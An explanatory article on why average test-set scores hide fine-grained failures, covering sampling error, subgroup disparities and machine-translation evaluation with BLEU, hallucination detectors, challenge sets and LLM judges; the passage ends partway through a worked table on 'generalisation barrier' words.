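# Why average test-set performance hides fine-grained generalisation failures

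## What a test-set average measures and what it leaves out

Machine learning builds software from examples, such as photographs with their labels or sentences with their translations. In training, a programmer runs an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit the examples, rather than writing rules by hand. The model should also work well on inputs that were not among those examples. To check this, developers usually keep some examples out of training, called the held-out test set, and use them only to measure the finished model.

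A test set is made up of instances, each of which pairs an input with its correct answer, or with a reference answer if several would be acceptable. In published tests, or benchmarks, instances are usually called items. A model's mean accuracy is the share of instances it gets right, with every instance counted equally. When a company or a research paper reports that a model "scores 95%", that figure is nearly always mean accuracy.

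The test examples have to be new because a model can score perfectly on its training examples without having learned anything general. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes the extreme case of a program that stores every training image with its label and looks the labels up. This program makes no mistakes on the training set but can only guess the label of a new image.

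Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that the field depends on. Model builders may do anything with the training set, and then they compete on the test set. Such contests began as a tool for deciding what to fund, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says they have become the dominant method of evaluating machine-learning models. Hardt lists several of the many complaints about them, including that researchers tune their models to the benchmark and that scores transfer poorly to the real world.

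Even if nobody tuned anything and the test data came from exactly the right source, a mean can be accurate and precise and still show very little about where a model fails. *Detecting and Understanding Generalization Barriers for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) contrasts performance "in an average sense" with fine-grained generalisation, which is how well a model handles particular unseen inputs, or parts of them.

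### What the average does well

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a model will read its X-rays correctly. It can't test the model on every X-ray it will ever take, so it tests a random sample. The accuracy on the sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected accuracy on all X-rays from the same source, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many possible samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same reasoning to tests of language models, treating the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions.

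How far off is the estimate likely to be? If *s* is the accuracy on the sample and *n* the number of instances, the typical size of the error (the standard error) is

√( *s* (1 − *s*) / *n* )

and an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of *s* will contain the true value in about 95% of samples. Take 10,000 instances and an accuracy of 95%. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.0022, and the 95% interval reaches about 0.4 percentage points either way. That is a lot of knowledge for the money. The population may run to billions of inputs, and its size does not even appear in the formula.

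The error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many instances. The interval is widest when accuracy is near 50%. For that case, *Generalization in Classification* calculates that a tester needs 10,000 instances to be 95% sure that the measured accuracy is within one point of the true accuracy. (A stricter bound, which does not rely on large-sample approximations, requires about 15,000.) *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports intervals of ±0.8 points on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and ±3.3 points on IFEval, which has 541 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions.

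People often care more about the gap between two models' scores than about either score alone, and a small test set can reliably detect only large gaps. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimates that 50 questions picked at random from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, can separate two models only if they differ by at least about 6 points, or about 4.5 points with 100 questions. According to *evalci* (2026), a 2-point gap is often within the noise even with a few thousand items. In Miller's worked example, detecting a true difference of 3 points four times out of five requires 969 questions.

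All of this assumes that the instances are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will tend to miss several questions about it. When Miller allowed for the grouping by passage, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Reusing a test set also raises the chance of getting a misleading score. If each of 20 models independently has a 5% chance of a misleading score, there is a 64% chance that at least one score is misleading. The problem gets worse when a developer looks at one model's test score before designing the next, because the test set then influences the models and is no longer fully held out.

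These problems affect how accurately the average is measured, and statisticians know how to address them. A larger or newer test set helps with all of them, but it doesn't restore the information that averaging removes.

### Averages in translation

Accuracy requires answers that are either right or wrong, but most translations can't be marked that way because a sentence can have many good translations. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed an automatic score to replace slow and costly human judges, and it became the standard measure in machine translation for many years.

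BLEU compares a machine's translation with one or more human reference translations. It counts how many of the machine's words also occur in a reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. A word counts only as many times as it appears in a reference, so if the machine outputs "the" seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", it scores two words out of seven. BLEU adds up the counts for each length over all the sentences in the test set and divides them by the number of runs of that length in the machine's output. The final score is the geometric mean of the four resulting proportions (the fourth root of their product), reduced by a penalty if the machine's output as a whole is too short. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

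BLEU adds up the counts across the whole test set before multiplying the four proportions, so it behaves differently for a test set than for a single sentence. An eleven-word translation that differs from its reference only in the fourth and eighth words matches nine of the eleven words but no run of four. One of the four proportions is therefore zero, and so is the sentence's BLEU, even if the translation is good. In the whole-test-set score, the same sentence adds eight unmatched four-word runs to a total of thousands. Papineni and colleagues knew that the geometric mean is harsh in such cases, but expected them to be extremely rare in test sets of reasonable size. Researchers who want a score for a single sentence, as Li and colleagues did, use a "smoothed" version in which one zero count doesn't make the whole score zero.

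BLEU's designers wrote that it needs to agree with human judgement only when averaged over a test corpus, and acknowledged that its scores on individual sentences would often disagree. On 500 Chinese sentences translated into English by three machine systems and two people, the five BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of English-speaking judges and 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. Five points are few for a correlation, but BLEU also reliably separated the two closest machine systems when the researchers split the test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences.

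The length penalty shows how pooling can hide errors in individual sentences. Papineni and colleagues deliberately computed it over the whole corpus to allow some freedom in individual sentences. If a system drops a clause from one sentence and pads another, the differences in length can cancel out, even though the first sentence is still missing a clause.

### How a good average can contain a bad failure

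A subgroup is a set of instances that share some property, such as a type of patient or a grammatical construction. If the subgroups cover the test set without overlapping, the overall accuracy is the sum, over all of them, of each subgroup's share of the instances times the model's accuracy on it:

overall accuracy = (share₁ × accuracy₁) + (share₂ × accuracy₂) + …

In a test set of 10,000 instances, a model might get only 40% of the instances right in a subgroup that makes up 2% of the set.

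| | Instances | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| All other instances | 9,800 | 9,420 | 380 | 96.1% |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

The mean is 95%, with the same interval of 0.4 points as before, and neither figure would reveal whether the model fails on every member of a subgroup. Such a failure is possible if the subgroup makes up no more than 5% of the test set.

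The average can also rise when a change makes the model worse on a small subgroup. Suppose the developers update this model so that accuracy on the other 9,800 instances rises by one point, while accuracy on the subgroup falls from 40% to zero. The gain adds 0.98 points to the mean and the loss subtracts 0.8. The new model scores about 95.2%, and the developers release it as an improvement.

The imbalance can be expressed as a subgroup's share of the errors divided by its share of the data. In the table, 2% of the instances produce 24% of the errors, a ratio of 12. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) applies this measure, under the name Disparity Ratio, to models that learn to inflect Japanese verbs. Two kinds of model averaged about 97% accuracy over five training seeds (numbers that fix the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights), so the high score was not due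 to one lucky run. The remaining errors clustered in a few rare verb classes.

Average scores also hide how much two models differ. Two models that each get 90% of a test set right could differ in correctness on anywhere from 0% of the instances, if they fail on exactly the same ones, to 20%, if their failures don't overlap. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 18%. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) argues for finer reporting and cites a breast-screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found.

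The overlap matters even to someone who only wants to know which average is higher. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes noise from questions that are easy for both models or hard for both. With 10,000 questions and two equal scores, the 95% interval around the gap is about 0.3 points either way if the models differ in correctness on 2% of the questions, and about 0.9 points if they differ on 20%. To calculate either interval, a researcher needs each model's result on each question, which the two published means don't provide.

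A test-set average also leaves out how harmful each error is. In a set of medical leaflets, a clumsy preposition and a dose ten times too high may each count as one wrong instance. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes failures from harms and defines the expected loss from failures as the product of three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure gets past the safeguards and causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. Mean accuracy is informative only about the first factor. Suppose two models are each wrong 5% of the time. If one in a hundred of the first model's errors causes harm, compared with one in five of the second's, and the harms are equally severe, the second model's expected loss is 20 times as large.

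Accuracy reduces several visibly different outcomes to one bit, according to *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), and the same response can be marked wrong or right depending on the grading method. Averaging over whole tasks also involves a judgement about how much each task should count. Burnell and colleagues point out that the leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, gives understanding sports the same weight as causal reasoning. That weighting may be right for some people, but it seems unlikely that many chose it.

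### The mix of inputs

A mean also depends on which instances went into it. If the difficult subgroup in the table grew from 2% of the inputs to 20%, the same model's overall accuracy would fall from 95% to about 85%. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The same program's accuracy would rise sharply if it were tested only on light-skinned faces.

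Average scores can rank two models in the wrong order when their test sets contain different mixes of easy and hard cases, an effect called Simpson's paradox. For example, a model that reads 98% of routine scans and 60% of difficult ones correctly is better on both kinds than a model that manages 96% and 50%. But if the first model's developers test it on an even mix of routine and difficult scans, while the second model's developers use a set in which only one scan in ten is difficult, the better model scores 79% and the worse one 91.4%.

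This reversal can happen only when the two models are tested on different mixes of subgroups. On a shared test set, each subgroup has the same share for both models, so the difference between their means is the sum of each share times the difference in accuracy on that subgroup. If one model is at least as accurate as the other in every subgroup, none of these terms is negative, and its mean can't be lower. This is a strong reason to test competing models on identical instances. However, a model with a higher mean can still be much worse on some subgroup, as the updated model with the abandoned subgroup shows.

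The mix of cases can differ unintentionally. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* notes that the overall figure for how well a method recovers from failures can depend on which cases happened to reach it as well as on the method itself.

### Looking closer costs data

Reporting accuracy separately for each subgroup works for large subgroups, but the estimates are imprecise for small ones. A subgroup that makes up 1% of a test set of 5,000 has 50 members. If the model gets 40 of them right, its accuracy there is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or nearly 6 points. The 95% interval extends about 11 points either way, so the true accuracy could be 70% or 90%. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 6,150 members of the subgroup, and finding that many by random sampling would take some 615,000 instances. Collecting members of the subgroup deliberately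 takes far less work, but someone has to know which subgroup to look for.

The usual interval also tends to be slightly too narrow for a test set this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations in which they knew the true accuracy. They found that the standard formula works for thousands of examples, but at 100 examples its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets everything right (*s* = 1), the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval wrongly excludes any accuracy below 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays sensible near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval runs from about 93% to 100% for 50 correct answers out of 50, and from about 67% to 89% for 40 out of 50.

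A clean record deserves particular suspicion when the failure is rare and serious. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate may still be about 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use this rule when reporting operations with no complications.

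The same calculation applies to tests of AI systems. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that putting a harm rate below 1% takes 299 clean prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can't rule out a rate of 0.57% even if a model refuses every one. Lowering the limit tenfold requires about ten times as many trials. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 5% again gives 29 clean trials to put the rate below 10% and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%.

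Comparing many subgroups at once can also mislead. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of 20 subgroups, and the test set has 50 instances of each. The measured accuracies will vary by chance, and the lowest of the 20 will on average be near 70%. Reporting only the worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) would therefore suggest a weakness that doesn't exist. A second sample from the same subgroup would probably give a higher figure.

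### Subgroups, instances and unstable answers

Three different things can go missing inside a mean, and a method that finds one of them may be useless for the others.

A failing subgroup is a set of inputs that share a property and that the model handles badly, like the rare classes of Japanese verb. To find it, a tester needs to know or guess the shared property, know which inputs have it, and have enough of those inputs for the result to be reliable.

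A failing instance is a single input that the model gets wrong. It may not belong to any identifiable subgroup, and subgroup scores can miss it because they are averages too. A score of 96% on a subgroup doesn't identify the 4% of members that the model gets wrong. A single wrong answer also doesn't show whether this kind of model nearly always fails on that input or was just unlucky in this training run. To find out, researchers can train the same model several times with different seeds and measure how often it gets the instance right, which is called the instance accuracy.

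Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a single trained model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Rewording the question can have the same effect. For example, one model with a mean accuracy of 90% might always answer the same 90% of questions correctly and always get the rest wrong, while another might have a 90% chance of getting each question right. If each question is asked once, both models will score about 90%, and the standard error, calculated in the usual way, will also be about the same. If every question is asked again, the first model's results will stay the same, while the second's will change from right to wrong or from wrong to right on about 18% of the questions.

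Rewording questions can similarly change which ones a model answers correctly. If a new phrasing turns 8% of the answers from right to wrong and another 8% from wrong to right, the mean stays the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing four sets of questions typically shifted language models' average accuracy by 5 points or less, and never by more than 7.3. On two of the sets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, a substantial share of individual answers changed even where the average hardly moved.

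## Severe translation errors behind good scores

An English–German translation system once translated advice to stay "at least six feet apart" as "at least six metres apart". *SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) uses this example to show how a serious mistake can escape the usual scores. In BLEU, one wrong word in the middle of a sentence removes up to ten matches with the reference: one single word, two pairs, three runs of three words and four runs of four. A harmless synonym that the reference translator didn't choose removes just as many.

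Much worse errors lower BLEU only slightly more. Suppose a system scores 37 on the usual 100-point scale for a test set of 3,000 sentences, and then starts producing complete nonsense for ten sentences of average length and quality. It loses a third of one per cent of its matches at each of the four n-gram lengths, so the geometric mean of the four proportions falls by the same fraction and BLEU drops from 37.0 to 36.9.

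BLEU pools the matches from all the sentences, but a few severe errors would barely change the score even without pooling. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) describes scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores, which also lets researchers calculate a standard deviation. With this method, ten zeros among 3,000 sentence scores still lower the mean by only about a third of one per cent.

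A test set of this size may also expose none of the errors that matter most. Raunak and colleagues therefore translated up to a million sentences and searched the output with detectors, programs that each look for one kind of error. Their detector for physical units has a table of acceptable German translations for each English unit. If the English contains a number followed by "feet" and the German contains none of the listed words for feet, the program flags the translation. Of 100 translations flagged by the first version, 28 were fine, often because the unit belonged to an idiom such as "missed by a mile". The researchers narrowed the conditions until all 100 flagged translations in a new sample were real errors. Because the conditions are so strict, the detectors miss some errors, so their counts are minimums.

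The researchers then compared two systems, one trained on all the available sentence pairs and the other on what remained after the usual filters for bad data. The unfiltered system had the higher BLEU, 32.4 against 31.4. It also did better on COMET, a metric that uses a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. But on a million other sentences, the detectors found more severe errors in the unfiltered system's output. It dropped content from 742 translations, compared with 309 for the filtered system, and got 1,000 numbers wrong, compared with 503. It also produced 37 hallucinations, which are translations with content that has no basis in the source sentence, while the filtered system produced none.

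At a rate of 37 hallucinations per million sentences, an ordinary test set of 3,000 sentences would contain about 0.1 on average, so roughly nine in ten such test sets would contain none.

A system can have both a high BLEU score and few severe errors, but BLEU is a poor guide to whether a particular fault has been fixed. A third system, which the researchers trained on data filtered by the detectors, had the best BLEU of the three (32.9) and only 8 hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues gave this system further training that included 20,000 artificial sentence pairs with correct units. Unit errors in 100,000 sentences fell from 19 to 2, while BLEU was 31.4 before and after. For the sentence about staying six feet apart, a reference-free version of COMET scored the wrong translation higher (8.73) than the corrected one (6.00).

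### Hallucinated translations

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, searched for hallucinations in clean, ordinary text, where they are hardest to find. The team trained a German–English system on two-thirds of a large collection of translated sentences and held back the rest, which left about 1.3 million sentences for testing after poor-quality pairs were removed. Earlier research had reported hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2%, and the team expected a rate near the bottom of that range.

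Because 1.3 million translations were too many to read, the researchers ran several automatic detectors, picked 3,415 translations that at least one detector had scored as suspicious, and gave them to professional translators. The translators found 294 hallucinations, 1,073 translations with other errors and 2,048 with nothing wrong. Hallucinations made up 9% of this sample, but that is a poor guide to the overall rate because the sample included only translations flagged by a detector. It shows only that at least 294 of the 1.3 million translations, or about 0.02%, were hallucinations.

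Some of the hallucinations keep repeating a phrase, which any reader would notice, but others are fluent. The system translated a German sentence about bus and underground tickets being too expensive, especially in Stockholm, as a statement that the hotel was in the centre of Stockholm, near the station. A sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view became praise for the friendly and helpful staff. A customer who can't read German would have no reason to doubt either translation.

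Most of the detectors did badly. One rule from earlier work flags any translation with almost no overlap with the reference, and it flagged only 2 of 1.3 million. COMET-QE, the version of COMET that needs no reference, was good at finding ordinary errors, but it caught fewer than half as many hallucinations as simple measures of the translation model's own uncertainty. It also missed nearly all the translations unrelated to the source.

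The best detector that works without a reference was also one of the simplest. As a translation model writes, it assigns a probability to each word, given the source sentence and the words so far. Guerreiro and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the *L* words (or pieces of words) in the output:

(1/*L*) × Σ log P(word *k* | source, earlier words)

A low value means the model had low confidence in its translation. This measure worked about as well as the full version of COMET, which can't be used on new text because it needs a human reference translation.

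Most of the hallucinations were unstable as well. The researchers took 200 translations that this measure had flagged and generated ten alternatives for each by switching off random parts of the network. They kept whichever alternative COMET-QE scored highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to a third of what it had been. So in most cases the model was able to translate the sentence and had simply been unlucky. (COMET-QE, which was so poor at detecting hallucinations, turned out to be good at choosing among alternatives.)

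This instability makes a fixed list of test sentences less useful. According to Raunak and colleagues, successive versions of a system may make the same kind of error in different sentences, so a list of sentences that the last version mistranslated goes out of date immediately. Failures caused by a particular grammatical construction are more repeatable, so researchers can write test sentences for them in advance.

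### Sentences written to be hard

A challenge set consists of test inputs written or chosen to probe specific difficulties, rather than sampled from ordinary use. For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences whose structure has to change in French. For instance, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", with the two names swapped. With two exceptions, they used words that occurred at least 100 times in the training data, so that a failure would point to grammar rather than vocabulary. Three bilingual judges answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, and ignored any other mistakes. All three gave the same answer for 89% of the translations.

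Neural networks were then replacing phrase-based systems, which assemble a translation from stored fragments. A phrase-based system translated 31% of the challenge sentences correctly, and 32% after training on extra French text. A neural system trained on the same sentence pairs scored 53%, and Google's much larger neural system scored 68%. On an ordinary test set, the first three systems had BLEU scores of 34.2, 36.5 and 36.9. The extra French text raised the phrase-based system's BLEU score by 2.3 points but its challenge-set score by only one point. The first neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU points higher than that improved system, yet it scored 21 points higher on the challenge set.

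That comparison was somewhat biased against phrase-based systems, because the researchers chose some of the sentences knowing where those systems tended to fail. With only 108 sentences, the 21-point gap also has a 95% interval of about 13 points either way. Still, even 8 points, at the low end, would be a substantial improvement, and BLEU scores reflected little of it.

The neural system did worse than the first phrase-based system on common idioms, getting none of six right while the phrase-based system got three. All four systems, including Google's, failed on every sentence of the "John misses Mary" type. Each construction has only 2 to 12 sentences, so these results can suggest where to look for weaknesses but can't reliably measure them. Isabelle and colleagues intended the challenge set to be used alongside ordinary test sets, which they considered necessary for predicting how a system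 will perform on new text.

Writing and marking the sentences by hand keeps such sets small. In *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Sperber and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write 1,000 English sentences for each of nine difficulties, including decimals, currencies and web addresses. For most of the difficulties, a program checked whether the crucial word or number appeared in an acceptable form. The pass rates mostly followed the ordinary scores, but they also exposed specific faults, such as an English–Spanish system translating part of a web address.

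The automatic marking had faults too. Idioms have too many possible translations to list, so the program compared each output with one good translation and one overly literal one. The researchers checked 100 German translations that had passed the idiom test and found that 59 should have failed.

### A different ranking for English–Russian systems

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition that ranks systems by human ratings of their translations. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested ten of the leading English–Russian systems on a challenge set of 465 items covering 55 linguistic phenomena. One item is "The skiers skied the trail clean of snow", which has no word-for-word Russian translation. The team graded a little over half of the outputs by matching them against stored patterns of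 right and wrong answers, and annotators marked the rest to the standard of a university course for professional translators.

| System | Items right | Rank on the challenge set | Official human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenyiil | 93.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Algharb | 93.1% | 1 | 5 |
| Yandex | 93.1% | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini | 91.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 89.7% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude-4 | 89.5% | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 5 | 3 |
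| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.2% | 5 | 6 |
| CommandA | 86.5% | 9 | 6 |
| UvA-MT | 83.7% | 10 | 10 |

Both rankings have Gemini at the top and UvA-MT at the bottom, but Yandex rises from eighth to joint first and Shy-hunyuan-MT drops from second to joint fifth. Manakhimova and colleagues think the official ratings give more credit for fluency and for coherence across a document, whereas their test rewards precision on one difficult point at a time.

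These changes in rank depend on few items. Yandex got 433 right and Shy-hunyuan-MT got 417, a gap of 3.4 points. If the two systems' errors are independent, the 95% interval around that gap is about 3.6 points either way. The researchers separated the systems with a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass than a two-tailed test. Each of the three annotators marked a different part of the output, so nobody measured how often they would have agreed.

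The ten systems averaged 89.9% overall and 97.0% on ambiguous words, but only 50.0% on semantic roles (who does what to whom in a sentence). Just 11 items tested semantic roles, but every system failed at least four of them.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark from observed failures, whereas people who write challenge sets have to guess what systems will find difficult. They set up a website where volunteers could submit texts that leading systems translate badly, and offered co-authorship to anyone with at least ten accepted examples.

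A contributor chose two languages, wrote a text in one and translated it into the other. (About 6% of the examples use an image, a recording or a video.) The website then showed translations by up to ten systems. After studying the mistakes, the contributor wrote one or more verification rules, which are conditions that a correct translation of that text must meet. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro checked every translation against every rule. The contributor could submit the example only if the human translation passed all the rules and all but two of the ten systems failed at least one.

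Another contributor who knew both languages then reviewed the submission. The reviewer had to confirm that an expert translator with the same information could have passed, and that the systems' errors were noticeable and significant. The first version of the benchmark has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, all from before September 2026. Each example has 1.8 rules on average. To compare systems, Zouhar and colleagues selected 911 text-only examples, favouring the hardest and those on which the systems' outputs varied most, while keeping a balance between language pairs.

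One example is the translation into Czech of the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, also means "sister" and refers to a woman, but the men's record shows that these nurses are men. The example's only rule is that "nurse" should not be translated as *sestra* or anything similar. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all failed because they wrote *sestry*, the plural of *sestra*. The human translator passed with *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers.

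A language model that is given the rule only has to look for one word when it grades these translations. Without the rule, it would have to spot the problem itself. If it misses the clue that the nurses are men when it translates the sentence, it may well miss it again when it grades someone else's translation.

Many of the examples are just as short. The Italian question "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" asks for the English word for *formaggio*. Most systems translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer.

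Low pass rates on this benchmark are partly a product of its design. Because no more than two of ten systems may pass an example when it is submitted, the ten can't average more than 20% at that point. On the 911 evaluation examples, with the model Gemma 4 as the checker, the ten systems that contributors saw average 15%. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passes 43.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol passes 34.4%. Zouhar and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test that does not estimate typical quality, so this score doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol mistranslates two-thirds of what people give it. A few examples are contrived, such as an English sentence without vowels that the system must translate into German without vowels.

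The examples are clearly also hard for systems other than the ten used as a filter. The researchers tested 19 systems that contributors never saw, and the best of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, passes only 21.0%.

Measuring how often ordinary translations go wrong requires sentences that nobody selected for difficulty. Raunak and colleagues ran their detectors on 100,000 such sentences in 2021 and found 318 errors in Google's translations, 54 in Amazon's and 25 in Microsoft's. The researchers worked at Microsoft, so the comparison between companies deserves some caution. Even Google's translations had only about three detected errors per 1,000 sentences, but the detectors cover just seven kinds of error and miss some of those.

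### Rules against judges and learned metrics

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Zouhar and colleagues used several language models as both verifiers and judges. As verifiers, the models checked translations against the rules. As judges, they rated each translation from 0 to 100 using a general description of good and bad quality, without seeing the rules. The table shows Gemma 4's results in both roles, along with scores from a 2022 version of COMET that works without a reference translation. The last two columns are human ratings.

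| Translator | Passes all rules | LLM judge | COMET without reference | People, rules hidden | People, rules shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.1% | 78.3 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 83.3 | 64.6 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 87.2 | 65.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.2% | 80.0 | 64.7 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.7% | 83.1 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
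| Gemma 4 | 12.0% | 84.8 | 66.5 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 77.3 | 67.0 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.9 | 69.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

When Gemma 4 judges translations without the rules, it gives GPT-5.6 Sol's an average score of 87.2 and the human ones 78.3. When it checks them against the rules, it passes 99.1% of the human translations but only 34.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gemma 4 also scores its own translations above the human ones, but passes only 12.0% of them when it checks the rules. COMET scores run almost exactly opposite to the pass rates, and the human translations score lower than those of all 29 systems in the full comparison.

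The 99.1% figure is weak evidence by itself, because an example could enter the benchmark only if its human translation passed, and the same person wrote the translation and the rules. A contributor with unusual views on how to translate "nurse" into Czech could have written a rule that nobody else would think of applying.

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether other people shared the contributors' views by asking 22 annotators to rate translations of 317 examples in 19 language pairs. The annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it out of 100, first without seeing the rules and then with the rules on the screen. Without the rules, the human translations scored highest, at 81.4, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.0. With the rules, the gap grew from 4.4 points to 22.7.

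The ratings made without the rules are the fairer check, because annotators who have read the rules partly adopt the contributor's idea of what matters. These ratings support the contributors' ranking of the translators, but give much less support to the huge gap between human and machine pass rates. Many translations that break a rule evidently seemed decent to readers who hadn't been told what to look for. Those readers may have missed the error or thought it minor.

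The researchers also used Kendall's tau to compare each method's ranking of the translators with the annotators' ranking. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.905 for the verifiers, 0.349 for the LLM judges and 0.162 for the automatic metrics. These figures are rough because the annotators rated only six systems and the human translations, which makes 21 pairs. A tau of 0.905 means that the verifiers reversed one pair, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The judges agreed with the annotators on about two-thirds of the pairs and the metrics on 58%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

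With rules, the choice of grading model also matters less. Across all the systems, the rankings from different verifiers had an average tau of 0.87 with one another, compared with 0.72 for judges and 0.35 for metrics. Models' bias towards their own translations was also smaller. Gemma 4 ranked its own translations higher than other models did, by 27.6% of the ranking's length when it was a judge and 8.9% when it was a verifier.

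Verifiers still make mistakes. The human translations passed on 99.9% of examples when Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them, as it had on the website, but on only 90.0% when the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. The rules may be sound in these cases, but a weak verifier can apparently misapply them about one time in ten.

In a further experiment, Zouhar and colleagues showed the translating models the rules before they translated, and the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because a rule can reveal the answer, for example by saying that *babka* means a pastry here. Other rules reveal much less, such as a requirement that the translation be a creative pun.

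When the models wrote their own rules for each text before translating it, the pass rate rose only to 12.9%. The models could usually avoid a mistake once someone had described it, but they were poor at predicting which mistakes they would make. The contributors' rules raised the pass rate by more than 80 points, but the average score from MetricX QE, a learned metric that works without a reference translation, fell slightly, from 81.7 to 79.7.

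## Finding the words that spoil a translation

A word can cause a translation error in a different part of the sentence. When Li and colleagues replaced *quēxiàn* ("defect") with *gēnjù* ("basis") in one Chinese sentence, their system translated the sentence much better. They call a word like *quēxiàn* a generalisation barrier because it worsens the translation of the whole sentence.

Ordinary test scores can't identify the words that spoil a translation. Li and colleagues trained three neural networks to translate Chinese into English. Over five test sets, the average BLEU score was 37.7 for a recurrent network, 43.0 for a convolutional network, and 45.2 for a transformer (the design behind today's language models). These averages leave little doubt that the transformer is best, but they don't show what in an unseen sentence causes it to fail, or whether the three networks have trouble with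 the same words.

### Two definitions of a barrier

The ideal definition of a barrier relies on human judgement. When a model translates a sentence badly, the barriers are the words changed in the smallest edit to the sentence after which people find the model's translation satisfactory. If several equally small edits work, the words from all of them count. The edit has to be as small as possible because almost any sentence becomes easy to translate once most of it is gone.

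Nobody could apply this definition to a whole test set, because the number of possible edits is enormous and people would have to judge every result. Li and colleagues therefore changed only one word at a time and used sentence-level BLEU instead of human judges. They kept the original reference translation, on the assumption that changing one word leaves it roughly valid. For each position in the sentence, the full procedure has four steps:

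1. Delete the word, and also replace it in turn with every word in the model's vocabulary.
2. Translate each edited sentence.
3. Score each translation against the original reference.
4. Discard every score that is no higher than the original sentence's score, and average the rest.

This average is the word's risk of being a barrier:

risk = (sum of the scores above the original score) / (number of such scores)

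A word has no risk value if no edit improves the translation. High risk has no natural cut-off, so Li and colleagues took the *k* riskiest words in each sentence, with *k* set to 5, 10 or 15.

Suppose the original translation scores 0.20, and consider six edits at each of two positions:

| | Scores after the six edits | Risk | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 0.15, 0.18, 0.19, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
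| Position B | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

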